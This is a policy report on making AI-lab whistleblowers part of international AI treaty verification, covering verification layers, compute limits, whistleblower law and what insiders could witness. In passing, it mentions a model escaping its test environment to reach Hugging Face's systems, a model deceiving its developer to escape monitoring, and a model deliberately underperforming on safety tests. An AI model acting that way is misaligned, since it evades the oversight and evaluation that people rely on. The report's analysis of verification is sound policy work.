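# Whistleblowing by AI Lab Employees as a Treaty Verification Channel

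## What would it mean to make insider reports part of treaty verification?

Since about 2023, AI policy researchers have been working out how states could agree to limit AI development, as they once agreed to limit nuclear missiles and chemical weapons. They worry that advanced systems could help terrorists build weapons of mass destruction, or could escape human control. A state that holds back while a rival continues falls behind, and it may still be harmed by a dangerous system the rival builds. So states will probably sign an agreement only if each can check what the others are doing, which arms control specialists call verification.

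In terms borrowed from computer security, the Prover is the state or firm whose compliance is in question, and the Verifier is the party that checks it, which could be another state or an international body. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, describes a cycle in which the Prover makes declarations about its computers and their use, the Verifier tests those declarations, and the parties then decide how to respond to any violation.

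Some of the people who work for the Prover, such as researchers, engineers, data center staff, suppliers and officials, will already know whether its declarations are true. A treaty could give these insiders a lawful way to tell an international inspectorate what they know. It could also protect those who come forward, perhaps pay them, and let the inspectorate check their reports on site. No AI treaty with such a channel exists, and neither does the inspectorate. Krawec (2026) notes in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* that there is no international regulatory body for AI.

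### The rules and the ways to check them

Proposed AI treaties usually start with a limit on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to produce a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with such a limit. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose staff want to halt the development of AI that outperforms humans at everything. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would cover models trained with far less compute than the largest models of 2025. The draft would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside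 a monitored facility.

Other proposals are looser. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, consider licenses for individual training runs and caps on the size of data centers. Baker and colleagues add rules requiring developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it widely. At the strict end, Scher and colleagues would ban some research because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. On the estimate they use, the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to about a third each year, so a limit on chips alone would slowly stop working.

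Whatever the rule, declarations leave the Verifier with four questions. Did the Prover use its declared chips as it claimed? Was that use allowed? Did the Prover also run something undeclared on the same chips? Does it have chips that nobody else knows about? A Prover who means to cheat will exploit whichever question the Verifier is worst at answering, so Baker and colleagues treat a regime's chance of catching a violation as roughly its chance of catching one on that question.

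There are a few families of methods for answering these questions. One uses the chips themselves or devices attached to them. Security features can log what a chip ran, taps can copy the data that passes between chips, and power meters can show whether a data center did more work than its owner declared. Another is inspections, in which people visit the site to count chips and check cameras and seals. Inspections have a long history outside AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 nuclear facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a disarmament research center at Uppsala University. Satellites and intelligence services can search for sites that the Prover never declared, though satellites can't reliably detect sites below about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100 chips, according to *How to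 Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). The last family, personnel-based methods, relies on the difficulty of getting a large group of people to keep a secret.

The case for using insider reports is clearest for bans on research. Unlike a forbidden training run, which draws power and occupies machines, forbidden research may need only a few researchers and ordinary computers, so the people who know about it are nearly the only evidence that it exists.

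Baker and colleagues arrange the strongest methods into six layers. Each layer is a set of similar methods that could answer all four questions without outside help, so if one layer fails, the others still work. The three technical layers are security features in chips, network taps, and power meters and similar sensors. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The technical layers still need a good deal of research before they could withstand a determined state's attempts to get around them. Baker and colleagues rate whistleblower programs as simple, well precedented and ready to use, but they consider their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal those people are.

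They describe the six layers as "largely independent", which seems fair for the technical layers but less so for the human ones. By using a small, vetted and closely watched team, the Prover would weaken three layers at once, because the team would file no reports, reveal little in interviews and be hard for a foreign intelligence service to recruit from. Intercepted communications might still expose it. Insiders also protect the technical layers, because someone has to find the flaw in a monitoring chip or swap out the tampered part, and that person can talk.

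### One report, from start to finish

Suppose the United States and China have led a group of states into an agreement like MIRI's draft. A company in one of these states has declared that one of its data centers only runs existing models for customers. An engineer there notices that about 2,000 chips have been exchanging far more data than that work requires. Training needs much more traffic between chips than serving customers does. The job isn't on any list of declared work the engineer has seen. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100 chips would take two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴ operations. Two thousand of them, working just as efficiently, would take about six days.

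The engineer tells the inspectorate which site and roughly which machines were involved, the dates, and what looked wrong. The message contains no code and no part of the model. Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties agree in advance that an insider may describe a suspected violation and say where to look, but may not take the company's secrets.

The inspectorate then compares the report with what the company declared. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a system in which the data center keeps a register of what its chips did, and the Verifier works out whether enough chip-hours remain unexplained to hide a violation. If the report gives a date and a location, inspectors can check the power readings for those machines that week, or ask the company to repeat a sample of the declared work and see whether the results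 match. The IAEA already works in a similar way. According to Krawec, the agency compares what a state declares with what its own inspectors collect and with all the other information it can find, including what governments volunteer about one another. Inspectors would use the engineer's report mainly to choose which of many records to check, so the report doesn't have to prove a violation by itself.

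If the numbers are inconsistent, the inspectorate can ask for an explanation first, and then for more intrusive checks or a temporary shutdown of the machines. A stronger measure is the challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Under MIRI's draft, the host state must open the site within 24 hours of the request. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. The accusing and accused states must both approve the inspectors, and no state has to accept more than 20 such visits a year.

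Before any of this can happen, the draft requires consensus on the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. Read literally, this rule would let either country veto an inspection of its own data center. *Article X*, an earlier version of the text on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book about superintelligence, required only a majority, but that removes the veto only once the council has more than two members. A report about a firm in a smaller country would lead to an inspection much more easily than one about a firm in the United States or China, the two states that matter most.

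If the inspectors do get in and confirm the run, verification ends and enforcement begins. The other parties then have to work out whether the company acted alone. Baker and colleagues suggest checking whether the host government reported the violation itself, since it was better placed than any foreigner to notice. The responses they list include sanctions, export controls, cyber attacks and physical attacks, and the other parties could also stop complying themselves. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), its draft agreement acknowledges a right of states to carry out narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence if other methods fail. Because the responses can be this severe, a mistaken or planted report could do serious harm.

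### Reports, leaks, interviews and spying

The same engineer could have gone to a newspaper. A press leak reaches everyone, including rivals and criminals who the company has good reason to keep away from its technology, and it can contain anything the leaker chooses to copy. The newspaper cannot enter the data center to check the story, and the government can deny it. A leak may still start an investigation. But a state has little reason to agree to leaks in advance, while it might agree to confidential reports on a short list of subjects.

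In an interview, the Verifier summons staff and asks the questions, whereas a whistleblower chooses to disclose. Interviewed employees can reveal a violation unintentionally, for instance when two colleagues describe the same week differently. In practice the two channels would probably overlap, because an insider could deliberately report a violation in a routine interview that everybody has to attend.

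A recruited spy may know exactly what the engineer knows and pass it on just as deliberately, but the information goes to a foreign intelligence service, and the Prover never agreed to this. Espionage's great advantage is that it works even against a state that refuses all cooperation. Its findings are harder for others to use, because a third country has trouble checking a claim that rests on a source it may not meet, and the service that holds the source has good reason to reveal as little as possible. Baker and colleagues doubt that states would let an international agency run its own spies. They point out, though, that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work, so an inspectorate for AI would very likely depend on spies whether or not it also heard from whistleblowers.

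A formal program adds the Prover's consent, given before anyone knows whose violation will come to light. The Prover accepts that its employees may speak to the inspectorate, that it may not punish them for doing so, and that inspectors may follow up. MIRI's draft, however, would protect insiders who take their evidence either to the coalition or to any member government. A Chinese engineer who went straight to Washington would then be a whistleblower under the treaty but presumably a spy under Chinese law, unless that law changed to match.

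### Where the idea comes from and where it stands

Wasil and colleagues set out an early version of the proposal in 2024. They list ten ways to verify an AI agreement and put whistleblowers among the five that a state can use unilaterally, along with satellite images, energy monitoring, customs data and the tracking of payments. They count whistleblowing as unilateral because one government can offer money and protection to another's engineers without asking permission. Their model is the American program that rewards people who report securities fraud. They anticipate that a state would respond by keeping the project small and secret, and by physically or digitally stopping employees from making contact. Their remedy, which they credit to Baker, is regular face-to-face conversations with staff, but these need the suspected state's agreement. Making the method hard to defeat therefore requires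 that state's cooperation, which is the best argument for writing it into a treaty.

Later that year Scher and Thiergart judged whistleblower programs and interviews "likely to be effective" for a wide range of claims. Baker and colleagues were more cautious in July 2025, though they made the programs a full layer of their scheme. By November 2025 the idea was in MIRI's draft treaty, which calls individuals who provide evidence "a key source of information".

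Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals for AI agreements and found protections for whistleblowers in five. Those five come from a small circle, so they are limited evidence of a consensus. Aaron Scher is the first author of two and Peter Barnett a co-author of two, and Wasil's group took a central part of its version from Baker. The fifth is a 2025 report from Oxford. The papers by Wasil, Baker and Scher draw on precedents in other fields and on conversations with experts, and nobody has yet tried such a program on an AI agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten also caution that hidden sites become harder to find as they shrink, and that smaller sites employ fewer people who could report them.

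Governments have agreed to far less than the drafts propose. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The announcements from both capitals quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) provide for a dialogue on risks and benefits and a line between the two governments in case of AI incidents, but don't mention inspections or reports from insiders. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. Trump said afterwards that they had not gone into what "minimum" meant, and he spoke out against strong regulation the same day, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

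One commitment from Shenzhen is more definite. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). People in the room would know whether an officer really made a decision or only approved what a machine proposed, which satellite images can't show.

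## What can AI lab employees report today, and to whom?

An AI lab employee who sees something wrong today can report it to the employer or to a national authority, such as a prosecutor or a regulator. An international channel would have to work alongside the laws that protect these reports. California's laws matter most, because most of the companies that build the largest models are headquartered there. Lawmakers and the press paid little attention to AI whistleblowers until a dispute at OpenAI in 2024.

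### The OpenAI dispute and what companies did next

In May 2024, OpenAI was reported to be pressing departing employees to promise never to criticize it. Those who refused stood to lose equity that had already vested. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) explains that the promise would have covered even criticism based on public facts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Equity is a large part of pay at these companies. Self-reported figures cited in *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) put the median engineer's pay at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity.

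OpenAI apologized and said it wouldn't enforce the terms. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected to broad confidentiality agreements and pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks the signatories feared weren't illegal yet.

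A treaty would remove part of this problem. Once a state had written the treaty's limits into its own law, a training run that exceeded them would be illegal, and ordinary whistleblower law would cover a report of it. Confidentiality agreements would still be an obstacle. They can keep people quiet even though American courts sometimes refuse to enforce them against genuine whistleblowers, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research institute LawAI.

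In October 2024, OpenAI became the first major AI company to publish its internal whistleblowing policy. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes the policy as general, with few specific guarantees. Reports go through OpenAI's legal team, which would also have to defend the company against them. In late 2025 Anthropic was about to publish a policy too, while Alphabet and Meta didn't answer Transformer's questions about theirs. Karl Koch, whose nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative campaigns for companies to publish these policies, told Transformer that one AI company had responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. OpenAI had not committed to publishing how many reports it receives or how it resolves them. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether employees trust the channel enough to use it.

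### California's SB 53

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. They can report to a government agency or to someone inside the company who has the power to act. The law does not cover contractors or reports of dangers that break no law.

SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, fills some of the second gap. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee of such a company can now report a breach of the law's transparency rules, such as a false public statement about catastrophic risk or a failure to tell the state about a serious incident.

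A smaller group can also report dangers that break no law. The statute, which FindLaw reproduces, defines these "covered employees" as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include injuries after someone steals a model, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. The reported danger must come from a "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

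Nobody yet knows how many people this group includes. LawAI thinks it could include everyone who works on information security, since they guard against theft, or only the few safety team members who study catastrophic risks. The engineer in the earlier example, who noticed suspicious traffic between chips, might not be covered under either reading. An engineer at an outside data center company would have an even weaker case for being covered.

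Covered employees can report to California's Attorney General, to "a federal authority", to a superior, or to a covered colleague with the power to investigate. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run an anonymous internal channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. An employee who suffers retaliation only has to show that the report contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is trivial for a developer of that size, but an employee can also sue.

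Critics say lawmakers conceded too much in the final weeks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the concessions to opponents, which included removing contractors from the whistleblower section, dropping independent audits, and cutting the maximum penalty for violations of the act from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025), in the San Francisco Public Press article *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, adds that early drafts also covered board members and corporate officers, and that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry.

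"Illusion" is too strong, because the statute expressly preserves every employee's right to report violations, and lawmakers lowered one threshold from 100 people in an earlier draft to 50. But the loss of coverage for contractors is serious for treaty verification, because AI companies often hire contractors to test their models for dangerous behavior, and many of the people who could spot hidden chips work for suppliers or data center operators.

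LawAI also complains that SB 53 doesn't require the Attorney General to keep reports confidential. SB 53 does exempt employees' reports from public records requests, and covered employees may use the Attorney General's existing hotline, whose staff must keep a caller's identity confidential during the initial review. But employees have no clear promise of confidentiality during the investigation after that review.

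SB 53's size threshold is also a hundred times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, one of the strictest proposals. A company that had never trained a model using more than 10²⁵ operations could break that treaty, and its employees would have no rights under SB 53. They would have to rely on section 1102.5, which would help only if the treaty's limits had become part of American law.

### Bills in Congress

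No federal statute protects all private-sector whistleblowers. Congress has protected them subject by subject, for example in railroads and food safety, and AI employees can sometimes use these older laws. The law firm Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) explains that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) takes reports about companies that mislead investors, can pay for information, and forbids companies to obstruct such reports. In 2024 lawyers for the OpenAI employees used this route to challenge the company's agreements.

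The main proposal to fill the gap is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate as S.1792 and in the House as H.R.3460. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to the Attorney General, regulators, law enforcement or any member of Congress. No contract could waive these rights, and an employee who proved retaliation would get their job back with double back pay.

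The danger standard comes from the law that covers federal employees. Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have applied it for decades without requiring a catastrophe, so an employee wouldn't have to estimate whether the death toll might pass 50. A secret training run could plausibly count as a danger to national security even if no American law prohibited it. But Bullock and Arnold doubt that the bill would protect warnings about highly speculative future harms.

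The phrase about failing to respond "appropriately" could cause more trouble. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that employees would have to prove both the danger and the inadequacy of the company's response, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. They want Congress to delete the phrase and extend the bill to cover staff of outside organizations that test models, as well as violations of state AI laws. Koch and Ganz worked on this analysis and on the two other 2026 pieces about whistleblower law cited above, so the three sources amount to one informed group of advocates. Their reading of the bill's wording still seems right.

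In June 2025 Bullock and Arnold thought the bill as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen. Twenty-two advocacy groups later backed it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. But the *S. 1792* page on Legisletter, a bill tracker, shows no action since the Senate sent the bill to committee on May 15, 2025. In June 2026 its sponsor, the Republican Chuck Grassley, and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Senate Democrats blocked the defense bill in July over the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). Bills that haven't passed lapse when a new Congress begins in January 2027. Democrats will then take over the majority, according to Dille's *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress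 to set AI safety standards* (2026).

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. Its whistleblower section would protect employees and independent contractors who report "AI violations", which DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes as violations of federal law or regulations related to AI. The section would apply to any employer, not only frontier developers, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*.

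The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes the draft as a way to raise leading state protections to a national standard. But on DLA Piper's reading, the draft would not cover dangers that break no law, while SB 53 covers them for at least some employees. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft would also override some state law for three years. If that clause applied to SB 53's whistleblower section, some Californians would lose protection they now have. On July 23 Obernolte, Trahan and four cosponsors introduced the draft's core rules for frontier developers as the FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.

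### The European Union's reporting tool

In late 2025 the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the most capable general-purpose models, launched a secure online tool for reporting concerns. Ganz and Koch call it the world's first whistleblowing channel to specialize in AI, though both advised on it. The EU's general whistleblowing directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law. It requires authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and give substantive feedback within three months.

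The European Commission's reporting channel is the closest that exists to an international one, because the Commission is not part of any national government. An employee in Paris can report to it without relying on the French authorities. But the Commission enforces EU law, not a treaty with the United States or China. An American employee who used the channel would still depend on American law for protection against an American employer.

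### Have employees' reports exposed any incidents?

It is unclear whether an employee first alerted the authorities to any of the lab incidents that came to light in 2026. In one incident, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues use this case to ask whether the law would have protected a hypothetical employee who warned the government beforehand, and they conclude that the answer is uncertain.

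Better evidence should come from California's Attorney General, who must publish anonymized yearly figures on reports from covered employees starting January 1, 2027. A low number would be hard to interpret, because there may have been few problems or employees may have been afraid to report them.

### Reports to foreign and international bodies

None of the American laws and bills described here names a foreign government or an international body as a permitted recipient. SB 53 lists only the Attorney General, federal authorities and the company itself as recipients for covered employees' reports. Section 1102.5 is broader, protecting reports to "a government or law enforcement agency" and testimony to "any public body conducting an investigation". A lawyer could argue that a treaty inspectorate fits those words, but few employees would want to risk their jobs on that argument.

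Trade secret law is stricter. Since 2016, a federal statute has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity doesn't cover disclosures to foreign officials. Even a careful report without code might reveal how many chips a company used and for what, and the company could sue over that. The proposed federal act would make reportable any lapse that lets a "foreign entity" acquire advanced AI technology, so a company could try to present a message to foreign inspectors as such a lapse.

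An employee's position is worse if the national authority is part of the violation, for example if a US agency secretly ordered a forbidden training run at a private lab. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", so whether the law covered a report would depend largely on whether the agency had a legal basis for the project, which an engineer could hardly judge. California's Attorney General doesn't answer to the federal government and might be willing to listen, but must strongly consider national security before passing a report on.

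The proposed federal act would let the engineer go to any member of Congress, bypassing the executive branch. But a complaint about retaliation would go first to the Secretary of Labor, who serves in the same administration as the agency. If the Secretary hadn't decided within 180 days, the engineer could sue in federal court. Another bill, S. 874, deals with contractors who suffer retaliation on a federal employee's orders, but it wouldn't let them report to foreign inspectors. The Senate took it up in April 2026, according to the Congressional Record, and Newsroom America lists a whistleblower bill with the same name on the House floor schedule for November 30.

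Neither SB 53 nor the proposed federal act protects disclosures to the press, and Ganz and Koch say that such protection would be unprecedented in the United States. Congress would have to amend both trade secret law and employment law before an American engineer could rely on the protection that MIRI's draft treaty promises to insiders.

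## Which treaty violations could insiders see?

Who could report a violation depends on how the Prover cheats. A hidden data center needs builders, electricians and suppliers, while two researchers could test a forbidden algorithm on a single server. Baker and colleagues list the staff who would know about false declarations, undeclared work in known data centers, and undeclared data centers. The table follows their list for these three violations and adds likely witnesses for the other violations. The evidence in the two right-hand columns is illustrative.

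| Violation | Who could know | What they might notice | What they could report without giving away secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| False declaration about a declared run | Researchers and engineers on the run; executives and officials who ordered the lie; specialists who fool the monitoring devices | The run used more chips, lasted longer or started from a different model than the company declared | Dates, number of chips, whether the run began from an existing model |
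| Undeclared use of a known data center | Staff who manage the machines; engineers on the secret project or on the legitimate project that hides it | Jobs missing from the register; busy machines that the register shows as idle | Rack numbers, job numbers, dates |
| Hidden data center | Builders, maintenance and security staff; suppliers of chips and power; finance, purchasing and legal staff | Far more power and cooling than the building's stated purpose needs | Address, power capacity, order numbers |
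| Diverted chips | Supplier and warehouse staff; purchasing staff; people who disable locks on the chips | "Scrapped" chips that still work; deliveries to the wrong address | Serial numbers, shipping dates, destination |
| Forbidden research | Researchers and their managers; staff who allocate computers to them | Experiments that don't match the team's registered plan | Topic, team, dates, where the records are |
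| Falsified safety tests | Staff who run the tests; outside testers; engineers who release the model | The released model isn't the one that passed; bad results have disappeared | Name and date of the test, a code identifying the model version |

### Lies about declared sites

A company that lies about a declared run usually has to misstate how much computation it used or where the model came from. Suppose it secretly trains a large model, then continues training that model in a small run that it declares as starting from scratch. The amount of computation declared for the small run is accurate and within the limit. But the engineers who launched the run would know the declaration was false, because a model trained from scratch produces gibberish at first, and this one could already write working code. They could report that the run loaded an existing model, and when it did so, without handing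 over either model.

The obvious witnesses to undeclared work in a known data center are the staff who manage the machines, since they see which jobs run where. The company also has to hide the extra work inside a legitimate project, and Baker and colleagues point out that engineers on that project could notice. If the register lists 4,000 chips for a customer service model and its engineers have only ever had 2,500, they know the register is wrong, even if they've never heard of the forbidden project.

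If the site has network taps or power meters, the company needs specialists who can fool them, and few people have the skills. One academic told Baker and colleagues that only a handful of American groups are very good at finding ways to attack hardware, and that these groups know one another. Another interviewee, who had worked in hardware manufacturing, said that changing an existing chip's design requires several layers of approval, which means many people at the manufacturer would normally know about it. But a determined state would probably turn instead to its own intelligence services, whose specialists are used to keeping secrets.

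### Hidden data centers and diverted chips

A hidden data center has the widest range of witnesses, many of whom don't need to know anything about AI. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how a site becomes harder to recognize from outside as it shrinks. A site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look odd on a building of its size. With 1,000 chips it can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, and with 100 it fits in a 12-meter container. The two smaller sites look ordinary from above, but the electrician who brought a megawatt of power into a small warehouse still knows that something unusual is inside.

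The electrician may not know what the power is for, though. Koopmanschap and Barten note that cryptocurrency mines also draw a high, steady load, and that the US government has identified 137 of them in the United States. A company could tell its contractors that it was building a cryptocurrency mine. The contractors' reports would then give inspectors an address and a reason to look, but the inspectors would have to find out what kind of chips were there.

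Attempts to hide a site can create new witnesses. Baker and colleagues give the example of an underwater data center, which satellites would miss but only a few companies have the experience to build. They also expect whistleblower programs to keep working if a developer splits its training across many small sites. That seems too optimistic for maintenance staff, who would each see one small, unremarkable site, but more plausible for the buyers and network engineers who connect the sites.

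Chip diversion is probably the easiest violation to report without giving away secrets, because a serial number reveals nothing about a model or an algorithm. Many chips could be diverted. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think others could trace much of the remainder, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. A warehouse clerk who knows where a shipment of 500 chips went could give inspectors the serial numbers to check against a treaty's register. But a clerk at the original supplier may see only a lawful sale to a trading company. In that case, the useful witness works for the trading company, which may have only a handful of employees and not belong to any AI program.

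### Falsified safety tests

If a treaty requires safety tests before release, the simplest way to cheat is to test one version of a model and release another. Scher and Thiergart point out that developers already change models between outside testing and release, so a difference doesn't prove bad faith, and the treaty would have to specify how much change it allows. An engineer who knows the versions differ could report a hash of each one. A hash is a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if the files change, but nobody can reconstruct the model from it.

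The developer can also test the right model badly. It could train the model to fail at dangerous tasks, or give it too little time and poor tools. An outsider who sees only the score can't easily tell whether the model is weak or was poorly tested, but the staff who set up the test know how hard they tried. They won't know if the model itself is deliberately underperforming, a possibility Scher and Thiergart also raise, so the result could be wrong even if everyone at the company is honest.

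Insiders are especially useful for checking vague promises, such as a commitment to let the safety team delay a release. Scher and Thiergart note that technical methods mostly verify narrow claims about models, whereas whistleblowers and interviews can show whether a company keeps such promises. Insiders may also be the only witnesses to a powerful model that a company never releases. Outsiders can often judge a released model by using it or by its effects on the economy, but two important uses, AI research and cyber operations, may leave few signs outside the company.

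### Forbidden research

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check a ban on AI research and ranks whistleblowers first among those aimed at covert projects. The ranking is an informal judgment, but it is supported by how little hardware such research can need. The paper cites a study by Peter Barnett of the algorithmic advances behind Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s for about half of those advances, so much of the research that MIRI's draft might ban would fit on the 16 chips that it lets anyone keep unmonitored. The same half needed less than about 10²¹ operations, which eight H100s can do in a day and a half, and a technician would see nothing unusual in a job that size.

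The remaining witnesses are the researchers, their managers and perhaps a colleague in the next office. People doing difficult research write down their ideas and results, so an insider could tell inspectors which team to visit and where it keeps its notes, and the inspectors could get a warrant for them. Copying the notes would be riskier than copying evidence in the other cases. A model fills many disks, but a researcher can sometimes explain a new algorithm in a few sentences. Even a careful description of the violation might give away the secret, so the insider's report should name the topic and leave out the method.

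Researchers may also not know whether their work is forbidden. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define which uses of computing power improve AI abilities, so that companies could limit them. They think the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect definition and would rather include some harmless work than miss work that matters. Their definition is meant for limits on computing, but a research ban would face the same difficulty. A broad definition makes violations easier to recognize but would also lead to reports about harmless work.

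A partial remedy on Scher's list is to require organizations likely to do forbidden research to register their research plans in advance. An employee could then report that their team had departed from its registered plan, without having to judge whether the work would make AI more capable.

### How one fact can expose a false declaration

Many employees who are unaware of a violation still know something that contradicts a declaration. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspectorate could show employees the parts of the declaration about their own work, in a secure room, and ask whether those parts are correct, or it could ask them for facts that should match the declaration and check their answers against it.

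If employees are shown the declaration and asked whether it is accurate, they can simply agree, out of loyalty or because it looks about right. Asking them without showing it avoids this problem, unless the company has told staff what to say. But a company that gives its technicians false figures to memorize also reveals to them that it is hiding something, which creates new witnesses. Asking first and showing the declaration afterwards would probably work best.

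Take a technician who looks after a hall with 40 racks of 32 H100s each, or 1,280 chips. The company has declared that 10 of the racks spent three weeks on an approved training run and that the other 30 were switched off. The technician replaced failed parts in all 40 racks over six weeks and remembers that they were running throughout. By Baker and colleagues' figures, an H100 has a top speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training commonly achieves about half of that. With 86,400 seconds in a day, the two accounts give:

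- **The declaration:** 320 chips × 21 days × 86,400 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 5.8 × 10²³ operations
- **The technician:** 1,280 chips × 42 days × 86,400 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 4.6 × 10²⁴ operations

MIRI's draft would allow the declared run under monitoring. The technician's figure is more than four times the level at which the draft bans training, and slightly more than the compute needed to train DeepSeek-R1.

The technician's figure is a maximum, because someone who replaces parts can't tell what the chips were calculating. The chips may have been serving customers or idle for some of the time. The company would have broken the ban if training took up more than about 22% of the chips' time. If the technician misremembers and the racks ran for only three weeks, the maximum falls to 2.3 × 10²⁴, which is still above the ban's limit.

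Inspectors can check the technician's story against electricity records, without seeing any code. At about one kilowatt per chip, the declared run would have used roughly 160 megawatt-hours. Forty racks running at full power for six weeks would have used about 1,290 megawatt-hours, eight times as much. The whole hall draws only 1.3 megawatts, far below what satellites can reliably detect, so without the technician, perhaps nobody would have thought to look at the records.

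This works only if the company has to declare what each rack did each week. If it declares one annual total for all its sites, no technician can tell whether the total is right. Companies could break down other figures in the same way. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company allocates its computing power. A team leader couldn't check the company-wide split but would know whether the figure for their own team was roughly right.

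### What compartmentalization hides

A Prover can divide forbidden work into pieces that look harmless. One team cleans text, another speeds up the traffic between chips, and a purchasing office buys hardware for what it believes is weather forecasting. Each employee could describe their own work honestly without mentioning a forbidden model.

Compartmentalization hides the purpose of work better than it hides physical facts. The technician in the example didn't know what the racks were for but could still count them. Compartmentalization is therefore less effective against an inspectorate that collects and compares small facts than against one that waits for someone to recognize and report a violation.

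A careful Prover would make sure that only people in on the secret knew anything that contradicted the declaration. It could put the whole forbidden run in a separate building, with its own guards and technicians, and leave the declared site exactly as described. Everyone at the declared site would then truthfully confirm the declaration, and the people in on the secret might all be loyal enough to lie. The inspectorate's best remaining chance of detecting the violation would be to hear from the separate building's suppliers and builders, who did their work before the guards arrived.

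Insiders are also poor witnesses to intentions. A company may buy 5,000 chips to serve customers and plan to train a forbidden model on them once inspectors lose interest. Its staff would see a permitted purchase. Even the executives may not have decided yet. An employee who reports a suspicion about what the company will do next year gives inspectors nothing to check. Insiders will be more useful if the treaty bans things that people can observe, such as keeping unregistered chips, than if it bans preparing to break the agreement.

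### If algorithms matter more than chips

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in models' abilities to better algorithms, though computing power remains very important. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

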